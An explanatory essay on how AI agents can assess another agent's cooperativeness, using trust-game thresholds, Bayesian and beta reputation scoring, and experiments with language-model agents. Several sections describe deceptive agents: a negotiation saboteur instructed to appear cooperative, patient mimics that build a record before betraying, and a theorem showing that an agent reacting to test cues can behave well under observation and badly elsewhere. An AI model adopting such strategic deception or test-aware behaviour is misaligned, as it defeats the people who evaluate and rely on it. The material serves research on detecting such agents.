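# How an AI agent can judge whether another agent is cooperative

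## The question and the kinds of evidence

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that plans and carries out tasks with little human supervision. Organisations use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers. As their suppliers and customers do the same, these agents begin to deal with agents that others have built and operate, and each must decide how far to rely on a counterpart whose aims it does not know. Strangers who trade with each other face a similar problem, but some of the possible answers are new, because software can be copied, inspected and test-run in ways that a human trader cannot.

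Suppose a small firm's purchasing agent needs a customer database cleaned up and finds an agent on a public registry offering to do the job. The firm's agent would have to pay in advance and hand over the database. The other agent may do good work, or it may take the fee, sell the data and come back the next day under another name. Such registries already exist. ERC-8004, a protocol that runs on Ethereum and other blockchains (public ledgers that no single company controls), issues identities to agents and stores the ratings clients give them. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted more than 170,000 agents on it by mid-May 2026, less than four months after its launch, though most entries were placeholders with no working agent behind them.

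The difficulty of the decision depends on who governs the place where the agents meet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, starts with the easiest case, in which a single organisation deploys every agent and therefore knows where each one came from. On a platform that several organisations share, common rules bind the companies behind the agents. On the open internet there may be no common authority, and the default stance between strangers is distrust. The firm's agent is in this last situation.

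### Acts, tendencies and trust

Cooperativeness is an agent's standing tendency to act for mutual benefit, even when betrayal would pay, whereas a cooperative act is a single event. If the stranger returns a clean database on Monday, that is one cooperative act, and very different kinds of agent could have done it. One might deal fairly as a matter of course. Another might want a larger contract next month and intend to cheat on that one. This is strategic cooperation, which means cooperating to gain trust or access while being ready to stop when betrayal pays. A third might never have noticed that the data were worth stealing.

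Cooperativeness consists of many properties. Cecilia Elena Tilli lists 27 in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, drawing on a 2025 workshop with experts from universities and industry. Tilli proposes studying such properties one at a time, partly because toy games are a poor guide to how advanced agents will behave in real settings.

| Cluster | Properties |
|---|---|
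| Fundamental motivational drivers | alignment, altruism, positional preferences (such as spite), impartiality, temporal discount factor |
| Modelling itself and others | theory of mind, trustworthiness assessment, self-awareness, baseline assumptions about unknown agents |
| Communication and commitments | transparency, credibility, trustworthiness, persuasiveness, coerciveness, deception |
| Normative intelligence and behaviour | accountability, normative competence, normative compliance, third-party sanctioning, establishment of institutions |
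| Strategic intelligence and behaviour | goal-directedness, consistency, rationality and decision theory, identifying equilibria, seeking Pareto improvements (changes that leave nobody worse off), coalition assessment, exploitability |

The table lists both desirable and undesirable properties, and Tilli doesn't claim that an agent should have them all. Two of them bear directly on the firm's problem. Trustworthiness is whether an agent keeps its commitments even when doing so is against its interests, and trustworthiness assessment is skill at judging whether others do. An agent could be honest but easy to cheat. Other properties make good conduct ambiguous. The temporal discount factor measures how much less an agent values later rewards than earlier ones, and accountability includes whether it assumes that its reputation will matter. A patient agent that expects others to remember its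 conduct has good reason to behave well for a long time, whether or not it cares about mutual benefit.

Many of these properties involve both capability, which is what an agent can do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do when it has the choice. For example, an agent may be able to deceive without being inclined to. The firm's agent has to worry about both, since a stranger may ruin the database through incompetence or sell it on purpose. In *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, Hu and Rong (2025) describe trust as an expectation of both competence and willingness. Sociologists make the same distinction. In *Rational Models*, Raub (2017) sets aside doubts about a partner's abilities in order to study the partner's incentive to abuse trust. Willingness is harder to judge than competence and is the main concern here. Skill doesn't make up for a lack of it, because a capable agent that means to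 cheat can do more damage than a clumsy one.

Trust is easily confused with trustworthiness. An agent trusts another when it accepts the risk that the other will betray it. Trustworthiness consists of whatever properties of the other agent make relying on it warranted. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who use AI may trust a system that doesn't deserve it, or fail to trust one that does.

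An agent that trusts another often checks its work less. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) uses this to measure trust. In a survival game, language models paid a coin each time they verified a teammate's work, and a wrong answer that nobody caught could be fatal. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games, and interpreted a drop in checking as trust. This measures how much risk an agent takes in relying on its partner, but not whether the partner deserves that trust.

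Trust also varies with the task. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) treats trust as a judgement about a particular act of reliance in its context, such as one coding agent building on another's output. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) separates reputation, the public record of an agent's reliability, from trust, which it describes as a private threshold the delegating agent sets for each job. An agent with an excellent reputation may therefore be trusted to format a spreadsheet but not to handle a payroll.

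### The trust game and its threshold

A small game makes the idea of a threshold exact. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, tell it as a story about Alice, who has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If she accepts and the assistant cooperates, the venture earns $50,000, which she and the company split. But the company may have instructed the assistant to fake a malfunction and siphon off the whole $150,000. In thousands of dollars, the payoffs are these:

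| What happens | Alice (the truster) | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Alice walks away | 0 | 0 |
| Alice trusts, the other side cooperates | 25 | 25 |
| Alice trusts, the other side betrays | −100 | 150 |

Alice moves first, and once she has handed over the money, nothing forces the other side to keep its promise. Raub, following the sociologist James Coleman, lists this lack of real commitment and the delay between the two moves among the defining features of a trust problem. If the other side cares only about its own payoff and the game happens once, it will take 150 rather than 25. Alice can foresee this, so she walks away. Both get nothing, although an honest deal would have given each of them 25.

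Alice's choice becomes more interesting when she thinks that the other side might be cooperative. Let *p* be the probability that it will cooperate if she trusts it. Trusting then brings her, on average,

25 × *p* − 100 × (1 − *p*) = 125 × *p* − 100.

Walking away brings 0. The two are equal when *p* is 100/125, or 0.8, and above that figure trusting is the better bet. At a probability of 0.9 she gains 12.5 on average; at 0.7 she loses 12.5. The same reasoning gives the trust threshold for any game of this shape:

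trust threshold = loss from betrayal ÷ (loss from betrayal + gain from cooperation).

Both the gain and the loss are relative to what the truster would have had by walking away. In a laboratory version that Raub describes, the truster can keep 20 points or send them to a partner. The experimenter triples what she sends, and the partner either returns 30 or keeps all 60. She stands to gain 10 or lose 20, so her threshold is two thirds.

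The formula does not include the other side's temptation, the 150, but a larger temptation makes betrayal more likely and so lowers *p*. Changing the size of the deal does not change the threshold if the loss and gain change in proportion. If Alice entrusted a tenth of her savings for a tenth of the profit, the threshold would still be 0.8. It falls when the loss shrinks relative to the gain, for example to 50/75, or two thirds, when insurance covers half of the loss. The calculation also treats each unit of money as equally important, so a truster whom the loss would ruin should demand a higher probability.

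### How evidence changes the odds

The threshold tells Alice how confident she needs to be, and Bayes' rule tells her how evidence should change her confidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 0.8 means four chances of cooperation for every chance of betrayal, or odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule then reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

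The likelihood ratio is the probability that a cooperative agent would produce the evidence, divided by the probability that a mimic would. A mimic is an uncooperative agent that produces the evidence a cooperative one would produce. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of cooperative agents and 30 per cent of mimics can show a certain credential. The ratio is 3. If Alice began with even odds that the other agent is cooperative, the credential raises them to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75, just short of her threshold. Further evidence with a ratio of 2 would raise the odds to 6 to 1, a probability of about 0.86, and she should accept.

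Her conclusion depends heavily on her starting odds. If she had initially believed that only one agent in ten was cooperative, her odds would have been 1 to 9, and the same two pieces of evidence would have raised them to 6 to 9, a probability of 0.4. Starting from 1 to 9, she would have needed a combined ratio of 36 to reach the threshold. In this calculation, the starting odds come from what the Cooperative AI Foundation list calls "baseline assumptions", the assumptions that an agent makes about unknown properties of others.

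Evidence that a mimic is as likely to supply as a cooperative agent has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds, even if it looks impressive. A polite greeting has a ratio close to 1, since a mimic can easily be polite. Evidence with a ratio below 1 lowers the odds that the agent is cooperative.

Ratios can be multiplied like this only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the agent's type. Fifty glowing reviews from accounts that one operator controls count as a single review. The odds are also about what type of agent Alice faces, while the threshold is about what the agent will do this time. In a single game with 150 on offer, a mimic betrays, so the probability that the agent is cooperative equals the probability that it will cooperate, provided cooperative agents always do. But a mimic waiting for a bigger prize may cooperate today, which makes cooperation today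 more likely than the agent being cooperative.

### Where the evidence comes from

A truster can draw on several separate sources of evidence about another agent. The most direct is its own experience. In Chen's game, for example, a model could carry over its impression of which teammates had been reliable in earlier rounds. Reports from others can also cover agents the truster has never met. For instance, a client of an ERC-8004 agent can leave a score that any later client can read. The truster can use either source to build a track record, which is the observed history of an agent's conduct.

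An agent's internals are its code, its learned parameters and the reasoning it produces in reaching a decision. In Kovařík and colleagues' story, the company eventually shares part of the assistant's source code, so Alice can pay a programmer to simulate the assistant before she decides. Identity and credentials are another kind of evidence. A trusted third party may sign a certificate about who operates an agent or what it is competent to do, and an attestation, a cryptographic or hardware-backed statement, can establish which software or model is running. An agent can also post a stake, something of value that it forfeits if it is found to have cheated, such as a deposit held by a neutral party. Willingness to post a stake may be evidence about the agent, and the threat of losing it makes betrayal less attractive.

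Hu and Rong sort the mechanisms that designers build into agent protocols into six types. Four of them, "brief" (a signed endorsement), "proof", "stake" and "reputation", fit the channels above fairly well. "Claim" is what an agent declares about itself, for instance in the AgentCard, a skills profile in Google's A2A protocol for communication between agents. Nobody has verified the claim, and a mimic can fill in the same card. "Constraint" means confining an agent so that it can do little harm whatever it intends, which Hu and Rong call "a substitute for trust rather than a measure of it". In the trust game, constraint would lower the threshold by reducing the loss, without changing *p*.

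### Four views of what should count

Researchers disagree about how much weight each kind of evidence deserves. Some think a track record is enough, so an agent should rely on a partner more, and check it less, as good conduct accumulates. The more capable models in Chen's game behaved this way. Sceptics reply that an agent that wants access can behave well until it stands to gain from betrayal, and Reid and colleagues call inference from behaviour "easily manipulated". Others propose that agents read or simulate each other, so that a truster learns what its counterpart would do before anything is at risk. Kovařík and colleagues analyse this possibility mathematically. Still others would rely mainly on credentials, stakes and signs that are too hard for a mimic to fake. Hu and Rong come close to this view when they recommend that proof and stake guard high-impact actions, with reputation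 in a supporting role.

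## The view that a track record is enough

Whoever trusts an agent gains or loses by what that agent does, and a bad motive that never affects conduct does them no harm. Conduct is also what outsiders can see. The firm with the messy database cannot read the stranger's intentions, but it can check whether the first batch of records came back clean. Someone who thinks a track record is enough can accept that some agents cooperate only strategically, and still ask why this matters if those agents have good reason to keep cooperating.

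Repeated dealing can give even a purely selfish company a reason to keep its promise. Suppose that Alice and the company play their game repeatedly, with probability *w* of another round after each one, and that Alice stops playing for good after one betrayal. A company that always cooperates earns 25 per round over an average of 1/(1 − *w*) rounds, while one that betrays her gets 150 once and then nothing. Cooperating earns at least as much when 25/(1 − *w*) is 150 or more, so *w* must be at least 5/6, which means an average of at least six rounds. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called this effect of future dealings on present conduct the "shadow of the future". A public registry strengthens the effect, because a bad rating also drives away other customers.

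Records also have a practical advantage. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Context Learning* that an agent may be able to tell which of its peers has usually been right, even though it often cannot tell whether a particular answer is right.

### From a record to a probability

Alice needs a probability that she can compare with her threshold of 0.8. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, derived one from a count of past outcomes, with online marketplaces such as eBay in mind:

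expected probability of a good outcome = (good outcomes + 1) ÷ (all outcomes + 2).

The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the other agent produces good outcomes with a fixed but unknown probability, and every value of that probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any dealings. Updating on the outcomes gives a beta distribution, which shows how plausible each value now is, and the formula gives its mean. An agent with no track record gets 1/2. Seven good outcomes and one bad one give 8/10, and 20 good outcomes out of 20 give 21/22, or about 0.955.

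Alice would reach her threshold after only three good outcomes out of three, which give an estimate of 4/5. That estimate is still uncertain, because on the same assumptions there is a 41 per cent chance that the company's true rate is below 0.8. After 20 good outcomes the chance is about 1 per cent. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, takes account of this difference by ranking agents on their number of past interactions as well as their score. The quick rise also depends on the flat starting assumption, so an agent that expects most strangers on a registry to be dishonest should require a longer record.

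Jøsang and Ismail let clients report that they were partly satisfied, and give more weight to reports from agents with a good reputation. They also reduce the weight of old evidence by multiplying the old totals by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 before adding each new outcome. With a factor of 0.9, 20 good outcomes out of 20 give a score of about 0.907, compared with 0.955 without forgetting.

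Forgetting matters most when a partner turns bad. Suppose that after those 20 good rounds the company starts to betray Alice every time, and that she keeps dealing until the estimate drops below 0.8. Without forgetting, she stops after five betrayals. With a factor of 0.9 she stops after two, which saves her $300,000. But an agent that forgets too fast can't trust even a partner that always cooperates. However long the good record, a factor of 0.9 keeps the estimate below 11/12, and a factor of 0.5 keeps it below 3/4, which is too low for Alice to deal.

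Designers of current multi-agent systems have adapted the method. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), each agent keeps its own ratings of its peers, based on their work and on testimony from witnesses whose credibility it also assesses. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) counts failures more heavily than successes. If a failure weighs three times as much as a success, an agent that is reliable nine times in ten settles at a score of 0.75. This weighting makes the score fall quickly when a partner starts failing, but the score is no longer a probability. Alice's threshold already accounts for the harm of betrayal, so comparing the score with it would count that harm twice.

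### Trust as less checking

A good record also saves the work of checking on a partner. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as reduced monitoring of a partner's conduct and studies it with evolutionary game theory, which models a population whose members play repeated games and tend to copy the strategies that earn most. In each round, two agents choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and checking what its partner did reduces an agent's payoff.

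The well-known strategy tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, so it pays the fee to check that move in every round. Perret and colleagues' trusting strategy begins the same way, but once it has seen enough cooperative moves, it keeps cooperating and checks only occasionally. If a check reveals a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. The settings they used most were three cooperative moves to earn trust, a one in four chance of a check in each round after that, a fee of 0.25 and 50 rounds. With these settings, two tit-for-tat players earn 37.5 each, and two trusting players earn about 46 each.

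Less checking invites exploitation, so Perret and colleagues included a strategy that cooperates until its partner relaxes and then always defects. Suppose defecting against a cooperator earns 2 points. The exploiter defects for about four rounds before a check catches it, and their formulas give it about 10 points over the whole game, compared with about 46 if it had stayed honest. If the truster checked only one round in 25, however, the exploiter would earn about 45, compared with 49 for honesty. A truster that gives up occasional checks therefore loses most of its protection against a dishonest partner.

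The trusting strategy did best when the fee for checking was moderate and the temptation to defect was high. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, adding the two trust-based strategies to the population raised cooperation at every fee that Perret and colleagues tried. Unconditional defection was still the most common strategy when the fee was high. In coordination games, where an agent does best by matching its partner, the trust-based strategies made little difference unless agents sometimes defected by mistake. Mistakes favour trust because a truster misses many of them, while two tit-for-tat players can retaliate against each other for a long time after a single mistake.

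How much an agent should check also depends on the task. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) notes that even a reliable partner's work may be worth checking when an error would have serious consequences. Checking an unreliable partner's work does little good if the result could not change the decision.

### How language models treat a proven partner

Chen's survival game, from June 2026, tests whether language models relax their checking in this way. Four agents try to leave an escape room. Each holds one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes when somebody volunteers the correct four-part password. A wrong password kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers in a round, one agent dies at random. An agent can spend one of its four coins to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it independently. Three of the agents were copies of the model under test. The fourth, D, followed a script that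 set when its answer would be wrong. Nobody told the others about D's errors, so they had to infer them from conflicting answers or a volunteer's death.

Chen tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, comparing each with a memoryless version of itself to separate trust from general caution. The table shows the average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
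|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

When D was reliable, the four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini cut it by about 40 per cent, and the change in Gemini 2.5 Flash was too small to distinguish from chance.

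The models reacted to failure differently. After D's single early mistake, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as it did with no memory, while Sonnet checked no more than it did when D had made no mistakes. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed more of their checks at D, whose puzzle rose from 7 to 48 per cent of GPT-5.1's checks and from 3 to 28 per cent of Gemini's. The two Claude models spread their checks over the whole team, including teammates that had never made a mistake. Models could also lose trust they had already formed. When D failed twice after three good games, Opus made 2.5 checks per game instead of 1.3.

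The timing of failures mattered as well. After two failures in a row, Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its checks at D, compared with 24 per cent when the two failures came four games apart. For Opus the figures were 53 and 37 per cent. The total amount of checking hardly differed. The beta formula with a forgetting factor of 0.9 slightly favours the partner whose failures came together. After the 11 games it gives a partner with two early failures in a row 0.80 and one with spread failures 0.79, because one of the spread failures is more recent. Chen suggests that the models carry a compressed story about their partner, and that two adjacent failures make a firmer story than two scattered ones. A partner could exploit this by spacing out its betrayals.

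Constant checking hurt performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored worst in every scenario, and 99 per cent of its deaths came when nobody volunteered a password. Only 44 per cent of its agents survived in the games with an unreliable D, compared with 84 per cent for GPT-5.1, which scored best throughout. This is partly because the game penalises delay, and most deaths for every model came when nobody volunteered. No single level of trust suited all conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost matched GPT-5.1 when D was reliable but fell to second-last whenever D failed in the first game. Sonnet scored lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro when D was reliable, but its score dropped less when D failed.

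Apart from the baseline, Chen ran each condition only five to ten times, and the puzzles were simple arithmetic. Because D had nothing to gain from a wrong answer, the experiment shows how models respond to a partner that makes mistakes, which is closer to a test of competence than of willingness.

### A saboteur at the negotiating table

A partner with a hidden aim is a harder case. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, built TASMAN, a series of negotiations in which one of five parties secretly wants the talks to fail. A deal settles five issues, with four options for each, and needs four of the five votes within 15 rounds. The saboteur poses as an ordinary party. According to its instructions, it will lose influence if it blocks constantly, and it will look cooperative if it sides with the majority when its vote makes no difference. The same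 parties played 20 games, and the only thing they carried over from one game to the next was a private trust score for each counterpart, which started at 0.5.

Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of updating the scores. In the first, the language model counted good and bad events, such as a kept commitment or an unexplained reversal, and a program applied the beta formula with a forgetting factor of 0.9. In the second, the model filled in a rubric of five measures, including how often a party had rejected a deal that failed by one vote. In the third, free-form version, the model chose its own criteria.

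An identification counted as correct when an honest party trusted the saboteur less than it trusted anyone else. Guessing would be correct a quarter of the time. The main analysis covers Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. In the main setting, where two of the honest parties were hard bargainers, 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments were correct by the fifth game. Over all 20 games, free-form judgement was the most accurate method for Gemini (about 98 per cent) and the least accurate for Grok (75 to 89 per cent). The rubric was the least accurate for Gemini (74 to 77 per cent) and the most accurate for Grok (95 to 97 per cent). The beta method was the most consistent, at 89 to 95 per cent for both.

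These figures somewhat overstate how well the beta method works. It raised honest parties' scores to between 0.75 and 0.80 but left the saboteur's between 0.42 and 0.51, close to a stranger's score, because the models found few clearly bad acts to report. The saboteur stood out only in comparison with the honest parties, and Alice, who is dealing with a single company, would have no honest parties to compare it with.

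Observers could also interpret the same conduct differently. In one free-form condition, Grok agents playing hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average trust of 0.56, while those playing more flexible parties gave it 0.31. The hard bargainers often took its steady refusals as a sign of reliability. Honest parties also identified the saboteur more often when it ran on Gemini (97 to 99 per cent of free-form assessments) than when it ran on Grok (89 to 96 per cent).

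Knowing whom to distrust did not by itself lead to more agreements. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in agreement, with the range across the three methods. "Guidance" means the agents also received instructions for using the scores when proposing and voting.

| Model and setting | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0 | 47.0–53.0 | 45.0–50.5 |
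| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5 | 41.0–46.5 | 50.5–53.5 |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5 | 43.0–48.5 | 42.5–52.5 |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5 | 35.5–45.0 | 58.0–68.5 |

Scores alone brought no statistically significant improvement in any condition. With guidance, Grok's agreement rate rose by as much as 23 percentage points. Gemini's rose by at most 16 points, although its best accuracy at identifying the saboteur was higher than Grok's. The guidance helped only when the scores were informative. When Sarker and colleagues paired it with random scores, or with every score fixed at 0.5, neither model improved significantly.

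The researchers call the lost value the trust–agreement gap. To measure part of it, they gave guided Grok agents the scores that unguided agents had formed. With one hard bargainer, this raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 points, although the information about the saboteur was the same. With two hard bargainers, the gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

The agents' private reasoning helps explain the gap. Every game contained deals that suited all the honest parties and could pass without the saboteur's vote. Often one honest hard bargainer held out for better terms and voted with the saboteur against such a deal. It usually knew who the saboteur was but hardly ever noticed that its own vote had become decisive. A good estimate of another agent's trustworthiness is therefore of little use to an agent that doesn't also work out how to act on it.

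### Learning which peer to believe

Zhou and colleagues found that models may ignore a peer's track record even when they have it. They trained small models to answer questions with the help of two peers, one of which had always been right and the other always wrong. They then reversed the peers' reliability on the final question. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse, but accuracy usually changed little because the models had mostly judged the answers themselves.

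Epistemic Context Learning, Zhou and colleagues' method, splits the task in two. The model first sees only the history and summarizes how reliable each peer has been. It then receives the new question and the peers' answers, along with its summary. In the main tests, the history covered four peers and five past questions and did not mark which answers were correct, so the model had to work that out.

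A track record is harder to use when the agent relying on it cannot grade the past work. In the adversarial version, one peer always gave the right answer and three argued plausibly for wrong ones. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general and professional knowledge, the models identified the reliable peer 82 to 100 per cent of the time. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the larger models did so at least 85 per cent of the time, but two small Qwen models did so only 40 to 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

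The method often improved the final answers. When peers gave answers without their reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.4 per cent on MMLU-Pro if it ignored the history and 96.7 per cent if it summarised the history first. When Zhou and colleagues made the trusted peer give a wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 46.7 per cent, below the 85.6 per cent it scored with no peers. GPT-5-mini gained only about one point from the history and lost just 4.5 points when the trusted peer was wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it checked more for itself.

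Compared with ignoring the history, Gemini gained about 12 points by relying on the record when the peer stayed reliable and lost about 38 when it did not. On these figures, relying on the record helps overall as long as the trusted peer goes wrong on fewer than about one question in four. That margin is generous if failures are random and every question matters equally, but much less reassuring if the peer can choose which question to fail on.

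### When the next deal is bigger

The beta model assumes that each agent's behaviour follows a fixed probability (ElSalamouny, 2009). The experiments mostly met a similar condition. Chen's D followed a script, Sarker and colleagues' saboteur wanted to block agreement from the first game, and Zhou and colleagues' bad peers had been bad all along. Even the peer that turned wrong did not choose when to do so, and Perret and colleagues' exploiter defects as soon as its partner relaxes instead of waiting for a larger gain. These results provide little evidence about a patient mimic, whose record would match a cooperative agent's until the betrayal.

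The shadow of the future also depends on the size of the next deal. Suppose Alice and the company expect ten rounds on average, so *w* is 0.9. Steady cooperation is worth 250 to the company and a single betrayal 150, so it cooperates. After 20 good rounds, Alice entrusts it with ten times her usual sum, once. Cooperating would now bring the company 250 in this round and about 225 from later ones, while betraying her would bring 1,500. Her estimate of 0.955 is based on deals in which cooperation paid the company more than betrayal.

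Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who attempted this kind of fraud on eBay with a fake painting priced at $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built up by praising each other and by making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase. Jøsang and Ismail's system can weight each rating by the value of the transaction, so that a string of small honest sales would count for little in judging a large one. An agent that wanted to cheat on a large sale would then first have to deal honestly in other large ones.

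## The view that conduct alone cannot settle it

Weighting ratings by value makes fraud more expensive, but a patient agent can deal honestly in large sales and wait to cheat in a larger one. Sceptics about track records think that no way of scoring the record solves this. If a mimic cooperates whenever a cooperative agent would, right up to the deal it is waiting for, each good act before that deal is equally likely from either agent. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so even twenty good acts don't change the odds that the agent is cooperative.

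### Three kinds of company

How much this matters depends on what kinds of agent a truster might be facing. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of the companies that might manage Alice's money are cooperative and always keep their promises. Another 30 per cent are careless and keep them 70 per cent of the time. The remaining 10 per cent are mimics, which cooperate until a deal is big enough to be worth betraying. After *n* good rounds in a row, Bayes' rule gives the three kinds relative weights of 0.6, 0.3 × 0.7ⁿ and 0.1. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the probabilities:

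| Good rounds in a row | Cooperative | Careless | Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.067 | 0.133 |
| 10 | 0.847 | 0.012 | 0.141 |
| 20 | 0.857 | 0.0003 | 0.143 |

The record is strong evidence against carelessness, since a careless company would get through 20 rounds without a failure less than once in a thousand tries. But a mimic is as likely to produce this record as a cooperative company, so the odds between those two stay at 6 to 1 in every row. The probability of a mimic even rises, because carelessness is nearly ruled out. Even a perfect record of a million rounds would leave the probability of a cooperative company at 6/7, or about 0.857.

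Now the company offers Alice a single larger deal. She would gain $25,000 if it cooperates and lose $400,000 if it betrays her, so her threshold is 400/425, or about 0.941. After 20 good rounds out of 20, the beta formula gives 0.955, so she should accept and would gain about $5,700 on average. In the three-type model, a mimic would betray her on this deal, so the probability of cooperation is only 0.857, and accepting costs her about $35,700 on average.

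Both calculations use the same 20 rounds. They differ because the beta formula assumes one fixed rate of cooperation for all deals, which rules out mimics from the start. The three-type model puts the chance of cooperation in another ordinary round above 0.999, higher than the beta formula does, because mimics also cooperate in ordinary rounds. For the large deal, however, Alice needs odds of 16 to 1 that the company is cooperative, and she has 6 to 1. No number of ordinary rounds would close that gap, but evidence from another channel with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 would.

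### Why a selfish agent would imitate a cooperative one

In this example, mimics wait by assumption. In the early 1980s, a group of economists worked out why a selfish player would choose to wait. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, began with the economist Reinhard Selten's puzzle about a chain store. A monopolist faces a series of possible competitors, one at a time. If a competitor enters the market, the monopolist either shares it or fights a price war. Fighting costs the monopolist 1, sharing leaves it with 0, and it makes a profit of more than 1 if the competitor stays out.

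If the players reason ahead, every competitor enters and the monopolist never fights, though intuitively it should fight the first few entrants to frighten off the rest. When the last competitor enters, there is nobody left to frighten, so the monopolist gives in. The second-last competitor can foresee this and knows that a fight now would change nothing later, so it enters too. The same reasoning carries back to the first competitor.

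Kreps and Wilson added a small doubt. The competitors now think that the monopolist may be a "strong" type, which does better by fighting, instead of the "weak" type described above. In their worked example the probability of a strong monopolist is 1/10, and a competitor that enters gains 0.5 if the monopolist gives in and loses 0.5 if it fights. Their solution works out as follows:

| Competitors left | Probability that the monopolist is strong | The next competitor | A weak monopolist, if challenged |
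|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.1 | stays out | always fights |
| 4 | 0.1 | stays out | fights 7 times in 9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | enters | fights 1 time in 3 |
| 2, after one fight | 0.25 | may enter | fights 1 time in 3 |
| 1, after two fights | 0.5 | may enter | gives in |

Conduct becomes informative only once a weak monopolist is tempted to stop imitating a strong one. While five or more competitors remain, both weak and strong monopolists would fight, so a fight would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and competitors would learn nothing from it. When three remain, a weak monopolist fights only one time in three, so a fight has a likelihood ratio of 3. That raises the odds that the monopolist is strong from 1:9 to 1:3, and a second fight makes them even.

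A tiny doubt is enough to produce this pattern. In the same example, if competitors think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the monopolist is strong, they stay out as long as more than ten of them remain. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) explain in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that if everyone is certain of the monopolist's motives, its past conduct is irrelevant to predicting its future conduct. They treat a player's reputation as the beliefs that others hold about its unknown characteristics, so a player with no unknown characteristics can't build one.

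The same logic can produce cooperation. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) study two players who know how many rounds they will play. If both are certain that the other is selfish, they defect in every round, for the same reason that the chain store's threats failed. But if one player sees a small chance that the other is committed to tit-for-tat, the other has good reason to imitate tit-for-tat even if it is selfish. A single defection would reveal that it is selfish and end cooperation on both sides. The gain from defecting has a fixed limit, while the value of continued cooperation grows with the number of rounds left.

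Kreps and colleagues give a formula for when a selfish player is certain to imitate a committed tit-for-tat player. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 1, mutual defection earns each 0, and a lone defector earns 1.5 while its victim loses 1. If the chance of a committed tit-for-tat player is 10 per cent, the selfish player imitates one while more than 72 rounds remain, and its partner "infers nothing" from its conduct during that time. If the chance is 1 per cent, more than 702 rounds must remain. Kreps and colleagues note that these limits are loose, so imitation may last much closer to the end. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model in experiments with people and found it a good predictor, although that does not establish that AI agents would play the same way.

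The models show that imitation can be rational, but not how common mimics are. Their results also depend on what uncertainty the modeller assumes. When the only uncertainty concerns one player's payoffs in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, Kreps and colleagues find that cooperation disappears again. Kreps and Wilson suspect that an analyst could obtain almost any outcome by choosing the initial uncertainty cleverly, and they say that game theory offers no help in choosing it. The players in these games also know when the last round will come, whereas Alice does not know which deal the company is waiting for.

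### The non-identifiability theorem

A more general argument holds even if the mimic is not rational. Statisticians call a property identifiable if different values would produce different patterns of data, so that enough data would reveal it. A theorem from research on testing language models gives conditions under which an agent's disposition is not identifiable from its conduct.

The theorem concerns an observer who sees an agent only in a certain range of situations, such as a set of safety tests or, in Alice's case, ordinary deals. A hypothesis about the agent specifies how likely it is to take each action in every possible situation, including situations outside that range. The agent may also pick up cues about which kind of situation it is in. The theorem then makes three assumptions:

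- The observer sees only a finite part of all the situations that could arise.
- The agent is flexible enough to act differently depending on the cues.
- At least two hypotheses agree about everything in the observed range and disagree somewhere outside it.

It follows that no test within the observed range can distinguish those two hypotheses. The probability of any sequence of events is the product of the probabilities of what the environment does and what the agent does in response. Both hypotheses assign the same probabilities at every step, so they assign the same probability to every possible set of observations, however large. A perfect record shows that the agent behaves well in the observed range, but some agents that do so may behave badly elsewhere.

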